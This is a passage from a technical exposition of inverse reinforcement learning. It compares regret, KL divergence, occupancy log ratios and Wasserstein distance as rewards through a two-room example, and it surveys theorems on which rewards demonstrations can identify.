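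The right-hand side is what the policy earns minus what the best policy would earn. This shortfall is the policy's *regret*, so the policy's return under $A^*$ is minus its regret. An agent that starts in the left room and presses buttons at random picks the wrong one half the time, and scores −0.25 per step on average under $A^*$. The discounts add up to 2, so its return is −0.5. Under the room reward, the same agent earns 0.5 out of a possible 1, which confirms that its regret is 0.5. The expert who goes right 62.2% of the time has a regret of 0.378.

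Regret is the score best described as a distance to optimal behaviour. It is zero exactly when the policy does as well as possible from its starting state, and it is measured in the units of the true reward. It is not a metric between policies, however, because two different policies can both have zero regret, for example when they press different buttons that tie for the highest reward.

Like the log-policy reward, the advantages depend on the dynamics they were computed under. If the buttons are swapped, pressing b in the left room keeps the agent there, and pressing a in the right room takes it out. The old advantages still give both presses a perfect 0, so an agent can collect 0 at every step and end up staying in the left room forever, with a real regret of 1.

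### Divergence from the expert

Nobody can compute $A^*$ without already knowing the true reward. Demonstrations reveal the expert's policy $\pi_E$, and the log-policy reward needs nothing else. An agent that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus with weight 1 maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\log\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]=-\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

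The first logarithm is the reward and the second comes from the entropy. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. So return plus entropy equals the negative of the discounted divergence from the expert, averaged over the states the learner visits.

For the random policy in the two rooms, the divergence at each step is

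$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.622}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.378}=0.031$$

and multiplying by 2 for the discounts gives 0.062. The long way round agrees. The random policy's log-policy return is −1.448, its entropy is 1.386, and they add up to −0.062.

This divergence is a kind of regret. Under the room reward, the random policy earns 0.5 from the left room plus the same 1.386 of entropy, or 1.886 in total. The soft value of the left room is 1.948, so the policy falls short of the soft-optimal expert by 0.062, which equals the divergence. For an expert with a different entropy weight $\alpha$, the reward $\alpha\log\pi_E$ gives a policy a total, including weighted entropy, of minus $\alpha$ times the divergence. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\alpha\log\pi_E$ approaches the optimal advantage and the shortfall becomes ordinary regret.

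The identity holds only with the entropy bonus. Without it, an agent in the two rooms that maximises the log-policy return learns the optimal policy instead of the expert's. It always presses the button that leads right and scores −0.948, while the expert scores −1.326. This happens because the log-policy reward in the two rooms is exactly the optimal advantage minus 0.474.

The KL divergence also depends on direction. The optimal policy's divergence from the expert is 0.948, but the expert's divergence from the optimal policy is infinite, because the expert sometimes presses a button that the optimal policy never presses. The average runs over states the learner visits, so disagreements in other states don't add to the divergence. For example, if a learner stays in the left room forever, what it would have done in the right room has no effect.

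### Log ratios that move with the learner

In adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL, a perfectly trained discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the log ratio of expert to learner occupancy, as Chirra and colleagues prove. AIRL pays the learner this number. If both occupancy measures are rescaled to add up to 1, the learner's average reward is

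$$\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\Big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$$

A random learner in the two rooms gets a reward of −0.366 for staying left, 0.134 for moving right, 0.438 for staying right and −0.062 for moving left. The average, weighted by how often it does each, is −0.040. Of that, 0.031 comes from the disagreement about buttons found above, and 0.009 arises because the learner divides its time between the rooms differently from the expert.

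Once the learner matches the expert, every ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ is 1 and every reward is 0. GAIL instead uses the reward $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, so its rewards settle at $\log 2$.

Until the learner matches the expert, the reward for a single action can change sign as the learner's behaviour changes. Moving right from the left room is always the best move there, and it earns 0.134 when the learner acts at random. When the learner always heads right, the same move earns −0.154, because the learner now makes it more often than the expert does. The log ratio indicates whether this particular learner should take an action more or less often, so reading it as the action's worth will sometimes give the wrong sign.

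The reward's zero point also matters in practice. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots, where every episode ran for 1,000 steps. AIRL did poorly on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games in which an episode can end early. They write that this is probably because most of AIRL's rewards are negative, so the agent does best by ending the game. An agent penalised at every step by its distance to optimal behaviour can likewise avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

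### Wasserstein distance

KL divergence ignores how far the learner strays from the expert's path. If the learner drives where the expert never went, the divergence is infinite, whether the learner is a centimetre or a kilometre off the path. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart their visits are. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) explain it with piles of dirt, which stand for the learner's visits, and holes, which stand for the expert's. The distance is the least total work needed to fill the holes, where work depends on how much dirt moves and how far. It requires a *ground distance* $d$, which measures how far apart any two state-action pairs are.

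A second way of writing the same quantity turns it into a statement about rewards, as Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed:

$$W(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)=\max_r\ \mathbb E_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[r]\qquad\text{with } |r(x)-r(y)|\le d(x,y)\text{ for all pairs } x,y$$

The reward $r$ is the function that best separates the expert's occupancy from the learner's, among functions that change no faster than the ground distance allows. Other limits on the function give other distances. For example, requiring only that $r$ lie between −1 and 1 gives the *total variation*, which does not depend on the ground distance.

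In the two-room example, the ground distance between the rooms is 1 and the buttons are ignored. Starting on the left, the expert spends 31.1% of its discounted time in the right room, and a random learner spends 25%. The distance between them is therefore 0.061, and the best separating function is the room reward, which makes the right room worth 1 more than the left. A learner that always heads right spends 50% of its discounted time in the right room, which is more than the expert does. The distance is then 0.189, and the best separating function makes the left room worth 1 more than the right.

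When the learner matches the expert, every function gives a difference of zero between the two, so the definition no longer determines which function is the reward. Xiao and colleagues reject GAIL's discriminator as a reward because it ends up flat, and they call their own function a valid reward. At an exact match, however, their function is determined only by a smoothing penalty that they added to make the problem easier to solve.

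The table gives all four scores for four policies that start in the left room. The scores in the first two columns are sums over discounted steps, whose weights sum to 2, and those in the last two use occupancies that sum to 1.

| Policy | Regret | KL from the expert's policy | KL between occupancies | Wasserstein, rooms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads right | 0 | 0.948 | 0.551 | 0.189 |
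| The expert (right 62.2% of the time) | 0.378 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| Always heads left | 1 | 1.948 | 1.347 | 0.311 |

Regret is the only score that ranks the optimal policy first. The other scores measure distance to an expert who goes the wrong way more than a third of the time, so an agent that presses buttons at random scores as closer to the expert than an agent that plays perfectly. These scores measure distance to optimal behaviour only if the expert is optimal, and in that case both KL columns become infinite for any learner that ever makes a mistake.

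Of the four, only the Wasserstein distance is a true metric, and it compares occupancies. GAIL is designed to reduce a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is also a metric. The rewards for the regret column and the first KL column stay fixed as the learner improves, but they are specific to one environment. The rewards for the last two columns are specific to one environment and one learner.

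Although the Wasserstein distance is a metric, its value depends on the ground distance someone chooses. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be a long walk apart. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced straight-line distance with distance in a space learned from random movement, where states are close together if one readily leads to the other. They matched pairs of successive states, so the demonstrations did not need to include actions.

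The versions with and without the learned space defined the distance in the same way and differed only in what counted as near. In a medium-sized maze, the method scored 145 with the learned space and 118 without it. All scores use the task's own reward, which the learner never saw. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shifted the starting positions, so that the agent began in places the expert had not shown, the scores were 143 and −17. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the learned space raised the score from almost zero to 35, although a rival method reached 44.

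Dadashi and colleagues compute a reward directly from the dirt-moving plan, without the separating function. As the agent moves, their program matches each step to the nearest unused demonstration steps and gives a smaller reward the farther away they are. Because it makes each match before the agent's later steps are known, the plan's total distance may be larger than the smallest possible. In their three-step illustration, the total is 7, while the best plan's is 5.

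The demonstrations alone fix the reward rule, so no discriminator has to be updated as the learner changes. But a demonstration step no longer counts once the program has used it up, so the same action in the same state can earn less later in the episode. The reward is therefore not a function of state and action alone, as it usually is. It still trains good imitators. From one demonstration, a simulated humanoid learned to run and scored above 7,000 on a task that other researchers had considered solved at 5,000, a score that corresponds to standing.

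### Penalties for missing a known optimum

An experimenter who knows the best behaviour can build the distance from it into the reward from the start. *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues, 2024) does this for mice pressing a lever for food. After each pellet, presses earn nothing for 60 seconds, and the first press after that delivers the next pellet. A 30-minute session therefore offers up to 30 pellets, and presses during the wait only waste energy. Some toxicants make mice press far more than usual during the wait.

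Let $x$ be what a mouse does, such as its number of presses in each part of the interval, and $x^*$ the best thing it could do. The reward is

$$R=-\theta\,\|x-x^*\|^2$$

with one value of $\theta$ for exposed mice and another for controls. A small $\theta$ means that the mice tolerate large departures from the optimum. To estimate it, Weisenthal and colleagues assume that all mice end up with the same reward, on the grounds that a mouse with less could change what it does. They also require the two values to add up to 1, because behaviour fixes only their ratio. In their worked example the optimum is 1, an exposed mouse does 3 and a control does 2. The squared distances are 4 and 1, so $\theta$ has to be four times larger for the control, which gives 0.2 for the exposed mouse and 0.8 for the control.

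The paper's real data came from an experiment in which some mice had breathed iron particles. The researchers averaged each mouse's presses over 25 sessions and weighted them by how much of the interval was left, so that mice, which can't time the interval exactly, would lose little for pressing slightly early. The estimate for exposed mice was 0.435. A value below 0.5 indicates more tolerance than the controls, and by the arithmetic above, 0.435 means that the exposed mice's weighted squared distance from the optimum was about 30% larger. The paper gives neither an uncertainty interval for the estimate nor the number of mice, so it is hard to tell how easily chance could have produced the result.

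This $\theta$ is a reasonable summary of how far two groups are from the experimenter's standard. It has a serious problem as an account of what mice want, because a mouse that maximised this reward would do exactly $x^*$ for any $\theta$ above zero. The reward therefore cannot explain why any mouse departs from the optimum. All the information about $\theta$ comes from assuming that the mice have equal rewards, which their behaviour cannot test.

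Weisenthal and colleagues offer $\theta$ mainly as an addition to the usual statistics, with the advantage that it needs no model of how exposure changes pressing. In 2,000 simulated experiments with 50 mice each, where exposure raised activity on average, $\theta$ gave the correct direction of the effect in 73.85% of experiments, and an ordinary comparison of group averages did so in 74.15%.

### Distance to a point in feature space

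A reward can contain a distance without measuring how far behaviour is from optimal. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and learn a point $\theta$ in the same space. The reward is $R(s)=-\tfrac12 d(\phi(s),\theta)^2$, so states whose features are closer to $\theta$ get a higher reward. They fit $\theta$ with a version of maximum entropy IRL.

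The fitted point represents a preferred kind of place. In the two-room example, if the right room has feature 1, the left room has feature 0, and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the fitted point is 1.5. The right room then gets a reward of −0.125 and the left −1.125, which gives the correct difference of 1. An agent that starts in the right room and stays there behaves optimally, with zero regret, but still receives −0.125 at every step.

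The novelty is that $d$ can be a distance in *hyperbolic* space, where the room available grows exponentially with distance from any centre. The method adds one coordinate to each list, $\phi_0=\sqrt{1+\|\phi\|^2}$ and likewise for $\theta$, and measures

$$d=\operatorname{arcosh}(\theta_0\phi_0-\theta\cdot\phi)$$

Another setting, curvature, controls how quickly the volume of the space grows with distance. If distance is measured in a straight line, its square is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature adds to the reward separately. In hyperbolic space the features interact, so the value of being near one object can depend on how near another is.

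Rusu and colleagues first tested this on Objectworld, a standard benchmark with coloured objects scattered over a grid, here 32 by 32 cells. The true reward is +1 where objects of two particular colours are both nearby, −1 where only the first colour is nearby and 0 elsewhere. Moves go in a random direction 30% of the time. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and measured the policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the optimal policy under the true reward.

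Over 16 repeats with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards did better than a linear reward, a straight-line distance and a neural network, as they did in four grids with the objects moved. They stayed ahead as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give the numbers. Since the true reward was known, these results are direct evidence that the learned rewards lead to good behaviour. The true reward in Objectworld is not a distance to a point, so the results don't support reading it as one.

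The second test used 26 recorded trajectories of visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Rusu and colleagues used 18 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The features were a visitor's distances to 13 exhibits and position on the floor. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the test visitors' paths and end points better than the alternatives, including a neural network with 1,601 parameters. Four people are very few for ranking methods, particularly when several curvatures were compared.

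They then tested whether the interactions in the fitted reward were related to visitors' behaviour. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they compared the interaction with how strongly visitors who approached one exhibit tended to approach the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the best hyperbolic reward, and a test that shuffled the exhibits' labels gave a p-value of 0.0026. Physical distance between exhibits did not explain the correlation.

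That is suggestive, with some reservations. The same 15 parameters determine all 78 interactions, so the model could not learn them pair by pair. The comparison also uses the visitors whose paths trained the model. The correlations were near zero for the linear and straight-line rewards, but those rewards have no interactions by construction, so they could not have done well. The program also drops a factor from the gradient for numerical stability, so the learned point need not be the one that makes the observed paths most likely.

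### When an advantage passes for a reward

Sometimes a method recovers an advantage and its users take it for a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied this in systems that learn from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm fits a function $g$ so that

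$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_1 g-\sum_2 g)}}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The usual assumption is that people compare the reward collected in each clip, which makes $g$ the reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people compare how well each clip was played. Imagine a task that costs 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips of two steps each cost 2, but in one the agent walks towards the goal and in the other it walks away. Most people would prefer the first. If they judge by regret in this way, the same formula holds with $A^*$ in place of the reward, and the algorithm learns the advantage without anybody noticing.

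Using the exact advantage as the reward does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because the shaping argument shows that the optimal policies are unchanged. Learning also gets easier, since each action's immediate reward already reflects its later consequences. The discount factor stops mattering too. In the two-room example, an agent with a discount of 0 is indifferent between the buttons under the room reward, because both give the same immediate reward, but under the advantage it still goes right.

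Real data give only an estimate of the advantage, and preferences don't determine its zero point, because adding a constant to $g$ changes no comparison between clips of equal length. The constant is harmless if all episodes are equally long, but it can change the optimal behaviour if the agent can end the episode. For example, the log-policy reward is the advantage minus 0.474. Suppose the right room has an exit after which the agent receives nothing more. Under the room reward, the agent should stay, for a return of 2. Under the log-policy reward without an entropy bonus, staying gives −0.474 per step, so the agent leaves.

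Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared two uses of the same learned function. One picks the action with the highest score, which is the right way to use an advantage. The other treats the scores as rewards and plans ahead. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The difference depended on the highest total score available from any loop, a path that returns to its starting point. If that total is positive, an undiscounted agent planning with these rewards circles forever and fails at a task that requires reaching an exit. If it is negative, the agent heads for an exit even when it should keep going. Either bias can also help when it suits the task. The sign of that total correctly predicted which use would do better in 73 of the 75 runs.

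The difference disappeared when they shifted the scores so that the best action in every state got exactly 0. They advise against doing this in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if people had actually been comparing rewards. They prefer to include clips that continue after the end of an episode, with nothing happening. This brought the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

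The same reading applies to language models trained on human preferences, including the original ChatGPT. Their developers fitted a score for each reply and trained the model as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount of 0. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the score is a reward. But if it is an advantage, the highest-scoring reply is the best one at any discount, so the same code is correct without changes. Which interpretation is right depends on how people compare replies. In an earlier study, Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted people's choices better than collected reward, but they do not claim that it describes all human preferences.

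## What theorems say demonstrations can determine

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or, for an inconsistent expert, soft-optimal. Identifiability theorems describe this set and the extra information that would shrink it. They usually assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the expert's policy exactly.

### The rewards that fit

Metelli and colleagues described the set for a strictly optimal expert in 2021. As Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate the result, a reward fits exactly when some $V$ and $\zeta$ give

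$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-\zeta(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is any function of the state, and the $V$ terms are potential shaping. The number $\zeta(s,a)$ is what the expert would lose by taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any nonnegative number for actions it avoids.

For the expert who always heads for the right-hand room, the formula has four free numbers: a $V$ for each room and a $\zeta$ for each wrong button. The reward also has four entries, so the demonstrations constrain it only through the two inequalities $\zeta\ge 0$. One of these requires the reward for staying left to be no greater than the average of the rewards for moving right and staying right.

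An inconsistent expert reveals more. With an entropy weight of 1, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the soft advantage, $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-V(s)$, so every fitting reward must take the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$$

Conversely, if $r$ is defined by this formula for an arbitrary function $V$, then $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. Exponentiating, summing over actions and taking the logarithm gives $V(s)$, because the probabilities sum to 1. So $V$ solves the soft value equation for $r$. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the soft value and $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy.

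Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and explained it by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, since those in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. They note that Magnac and Thesmar had a similar result in economics in 2002.

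In the two rooms the free numbers are $V_L$ and $V_R$. Raising both by the same amount adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless as long as the agent cannot end the episode. That leaves the difference $d=V_R-V_L$ free. If staying left has reward 0, the formula gives rewards of $0.5-0.5d$ for moving right, $0.5+0.5d$ for staying right and $d$ for moving left.

| $d$ | Stay left | Move right | Stay right | Move left | What the reward favours |
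|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Entering the right room, with a charge for leaving |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | The expert's usual buttons (log-policy reward plus a constant) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Being in the right room (the room reward) |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | Leaving the right room above all |

An expert with any of these rewards goes right 62.2% of the time, so only a prior could favour one row over another. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the Q-value, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later. The policy depends on the total, so we can't tell from it how much comes from each part.

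The model of the expert's mistakes makes little difference here. If the expert errs according to the optimal advantage $A^*$, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed, its action probabilities reveal $A^*$. But the reward is $A^*(s,a)+V^*(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^*(s')]$, and the expert's choices constrain $V^*$ no more than before.

### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts two rewards in the same class if a source of data would look identical under both. The data are good enough for an intended use if rewards in the same class always give the same result in that use. For an inconsistent expert, all the rewards in the table are in one class. They all have the same best policy for these two rooms, so the data are good enough for finding that policy, but not for determining whether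 the expert likes the right room.

They also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds an ambiguity that they call *$S'$-redistribution*. Only the reward's average over next states affects behaviour. For example, if a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so an expert who maximises expected return buys the ticket equally often under both. Given the formula of Cao and colleagues, a soft-optimal policy therefore determines a reward of this kind up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution.

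Redistribution can also set the reward for impossible transitions to any value. In the two rooms, the reward for pressing button a on the left and arriving on the right could be a million without changing the demonstrations.

### A second environment or a second discount factor

To separate immediate from future reward, the observer can change the future and leave the reward alone. Suppose two experts share a reward but face different dynamics or use different discount factors. Two candidate rewards that both fit the first expert differ by some shaping potential $w$. If they also fit the second expert, they differ by a potential $\tilde w$ for that environment, so

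$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[w(s')]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb E}[\tilde w(s')]\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant. A constant potential changes every reward by the same amount. This leads directly to their theorem that, in a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward fits both experts, up to an added constant.

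The original button layout and the swapped one, where a moves and b stays, make such a pair. With the room reward, the expert goes right 62.2% of the time in both. Let $d$ be the amount by which the right room's soft value exceeds the left's in the original layout, and let $e$ be the same difference in the swapped one. Both layouts must give the same answer when we ask how much more button b pays than button a in the left room:

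$$0.5-0.5d=-0.5+0.5e$$

They must also agree on how much more button a pays in the right room than in the left:

$$0.5+0.5d=-0.5+1.5e$$

The only solution is $d=e=1$. Both buttons then give the same reward, and the right room gives 1 more than the left. This rules out the other three rows of the table.

The data also provide a check on the assumption that the reward is shared. The log-odds of going right are the logarithm of the probability of going right divided by the probability of going left. If one reward explains both layouts, the sum of these log-odds over the two layouts must be the same in each room. Here the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in both rooms.

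A second discount factor can also remove the ambiguity. Under the room reward, an expert with a discount of 0 presses each button half the time. The two buttons must therefore give equal rewards, so $0.5-0.5d=0$ and $d=1$. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with that of Amin and Singh, who considered strictly optimal experts. The behavior of those experts determines a state-only reward up to scale as well as a constant, and it must be observed in several well-chosen environments.

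Some pairs of experts are much less sensitive to estimation errors than others. Suppose the observer knows the first expert's policy exactly but overestimates how often the second goes right by one percentage point in both rooms. With the swapped buttons, the estimated gap between staying right and staying left is 1.02 instead of 1. With the original buttons, it is 0.96 if the second expert's discount is 0. If that discount is 0.6, the estimate is 1.22, because the two experts behave so similarly that a small error looks like a real difference. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, the linear system has to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't turn into large errors in the answer.

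Changing the discount does not help identify the reward if actions have no effect on which state comes next. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. At any discount, the soft-optimal expert acts at random, exactly as it would if all states had the same reward.

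### Deterministic dynamics and a known deadline

Observing experts who act under a fixed deadline can substitute for observing them in a second environment. Kim and colleagues study experts who start in a known state, face deterministic dynamics and stop after a fixed number of steps. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its return, so if one trajectory is $e$ times as likely as another, its return is higher by 1. The observer can therefore learn every trajectory's return up to one shared constant, and they call this *weak identifiability*.

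*Strong identifiability* means that the reward of each state and action can be learned up to a constant. Each trajectory gives one linear equation for these rewards, so strong identifiability requires the possible trajectories to be varied enough for the equations to have a single solution.

In the two-room example, two presses are enough. Suppose the expert starts in the left room and receives no reward after the second press. Under the room reward, its last press is 50–50 in both rooms, so neither button gives more reward. Its first press leads to the right room 62.2% of the time, so the right room must be worth 1 more than the left, or 0.5 more after discounting by one step.

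Cao and colleagues generalised the condition. With deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the expert can reach every state from the start and stay put in the starting state, provided the deadline allows at least one more step than the farthest state requires. If the expert can't stay put, it needs round trips from the start whose lengths have no common divisor above 1. These results also assume that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows what the expert receives at the end.

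A commuter who always alternates between home and work, but can choose among rooms in each place, does not meet the condition on round trips. With a discount of 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every room at home and subtracting 2 from that of every room at work changes the total discounted reward of all trajectories from the same start by the same amount. So no record of the commuter's choices can show whether they prefer home or work.

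### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Data from a single environment can also identify the reward if the observer supplies the missing numbers. Economists often set the reward of one action in advance, for example zero for not buying a car. If action $a_0$ is known to pay $k(s)$, the formula for fitting rewards gives one equation per state:

$$V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_0]=k(s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$$

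These equations have exactly one solution whenever the discount is below 1, so they determine $V$ and therefore every other reward. The observer can instead specify a policy's average reward in each state. The equations are then the same, except that they average both the expected next value and $\log\pi$ over that policy's actions.

The answer depends on the number supplied. If the observer sets the reward for button a to 0 in the left room and 1 in the right, the equations return the room reward. If the observer treats button a as "doing nothing" and sets its reward to 0 in both rooms, the equations return the first row of the table, where the expert is rewarded for entering the right room but not for being there. Both answers fit the behaviour perfectly, so no test on this data could show which is wrong. If the observer instead assumes that the reward for random presses averages 0 in each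 room, the equations return the log-policy reward plus a constant.

Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did in AIRL's split network. Demonstrations can contradict this assumption, unlike the assumption of a fixed action. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's choices in each room are enough to determine the difference $d$ between the two soft values, and the two results must agree. For the expert who dislikes pressing button b, the log-odds of going right are −1 in the left room and +1 in the right, which would require $d$ to be both −2 and 2, so no reward that depends only on the room explains this expert.

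Even if such a reward fits, it may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what their uniqueness condition requires of the actions, and corrected it. Two states are linked if the expert could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. For deterministic dynamics, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The two rooms are linked because each button in the left room leads to a different room, but the commuter's home and work are not linked.

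### Goals and biases

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

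If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. So the expert who always heads right may want the right room and plan well, want the left room and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit.

A second environment doesn't help, because an expert who wants the left room but reliably does the worst thing for itself will head right under both button layouts. Similarly, reversing the signs of both the 62.2% expert's reward and its planner leaves its behavior unchanged in both layouts. The two-layout solution would then give the right room a reward 1 higher than the left room's, when it is really 1 lower.

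The natural reply is that such explanations are far-fetched and that a sensible observer prefers simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, with only a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of these pairs:

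- a reward of zero and a planner that always returns this policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest.

All three explanations are about as short as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer, because it includes judgements about which actions were mistakes, and the policy contains no such judgements. Reversing the signs in the realistic account takes only a few more instructions, so an account that gives the person the opposite goals is about as simple.

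The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. The claim therefore covers only reasonable languages, a notion nobody has defined satisfactorily. One might also object that the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably contains something like goals and planning, which an observer could find by looking inside it. That seems a fair answer to the explanation from habit, but it helps less with reversed signs, because nothing in the program would show whether a number stands for something the person wants or something they avoid.

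People do judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what counts as a mistake, which no one could have derived from behaviour alone. An algorithm would need to get such assumptions from a source other than behaviour.

### Models that are slightly wrong

A model of the expert that is slightly wrong is a more practical concern than one in which people plan to defeat themselves, which few researchers would seriously propose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an expert may depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong.

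Some errors are mild. Assuming the wrong entropy weight, for example, only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the best policies the same. Assuming the wrong discount factor can be more serious. Suppose a visit to the dentist has a reward of −1 today and brings a reward of 3 at the next step. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 values going at −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 more than staying at home, and so goes 85% of the time. An observer who knows about the later reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 values it at only 1.5, and so infers that the visit itself has a reward of 0.2 instead of −1.

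Researchers have tried to build the missing assumptions into better models. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount hyperbolically, so that their preference between two rewards can reverse as the earlier one gets close. The model infers this bias and the person's preferences together. Singh and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues confirmed experimentally in 2021 that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

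### Demonstrators of differing skill

Another kind of extra assumption concerns how good the demonstrators are. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that has recordings of both professional and less experienced drivers. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much return each of the others loses. This rules out reward functions under which a weaker driver's mistakes would lose more return than that limit.

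Suppose the optimal expert in the two rooms always heads right, and a second expert presses buttons at random but loses at most 0.5 of return starting from either room. If the reward depends only on the room, the random presser's loss is half the gap between the rooms' rewards. The gap must therefore lie between 0 and 1, whereas without the second expert it could be any non-negative number. The second expert is informative because it behaves differently from the first and still does fairly well. Another optimal expert would add no information, and neither would a loss limit so loose that every policy meets it.

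*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator instead has a declared limit on its loss, and the feasible set contains the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 for the expert who goes right 62.2% of the time from the left room. If the reward is 1 in the right room and 0 in the left, this expert loses 0.378, which is within the limit. If the rewards are swapped, it loses 0.622, so the limit rules out that reward function.

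Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close this set comes to the one an optimal expert would give. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to resemble the optimal policy and have a small declared loss. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward, it requires a demonstrator whose loss limit excludes that reward. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error while Kim and colleagues' own error bound becomes arbitrarily small.

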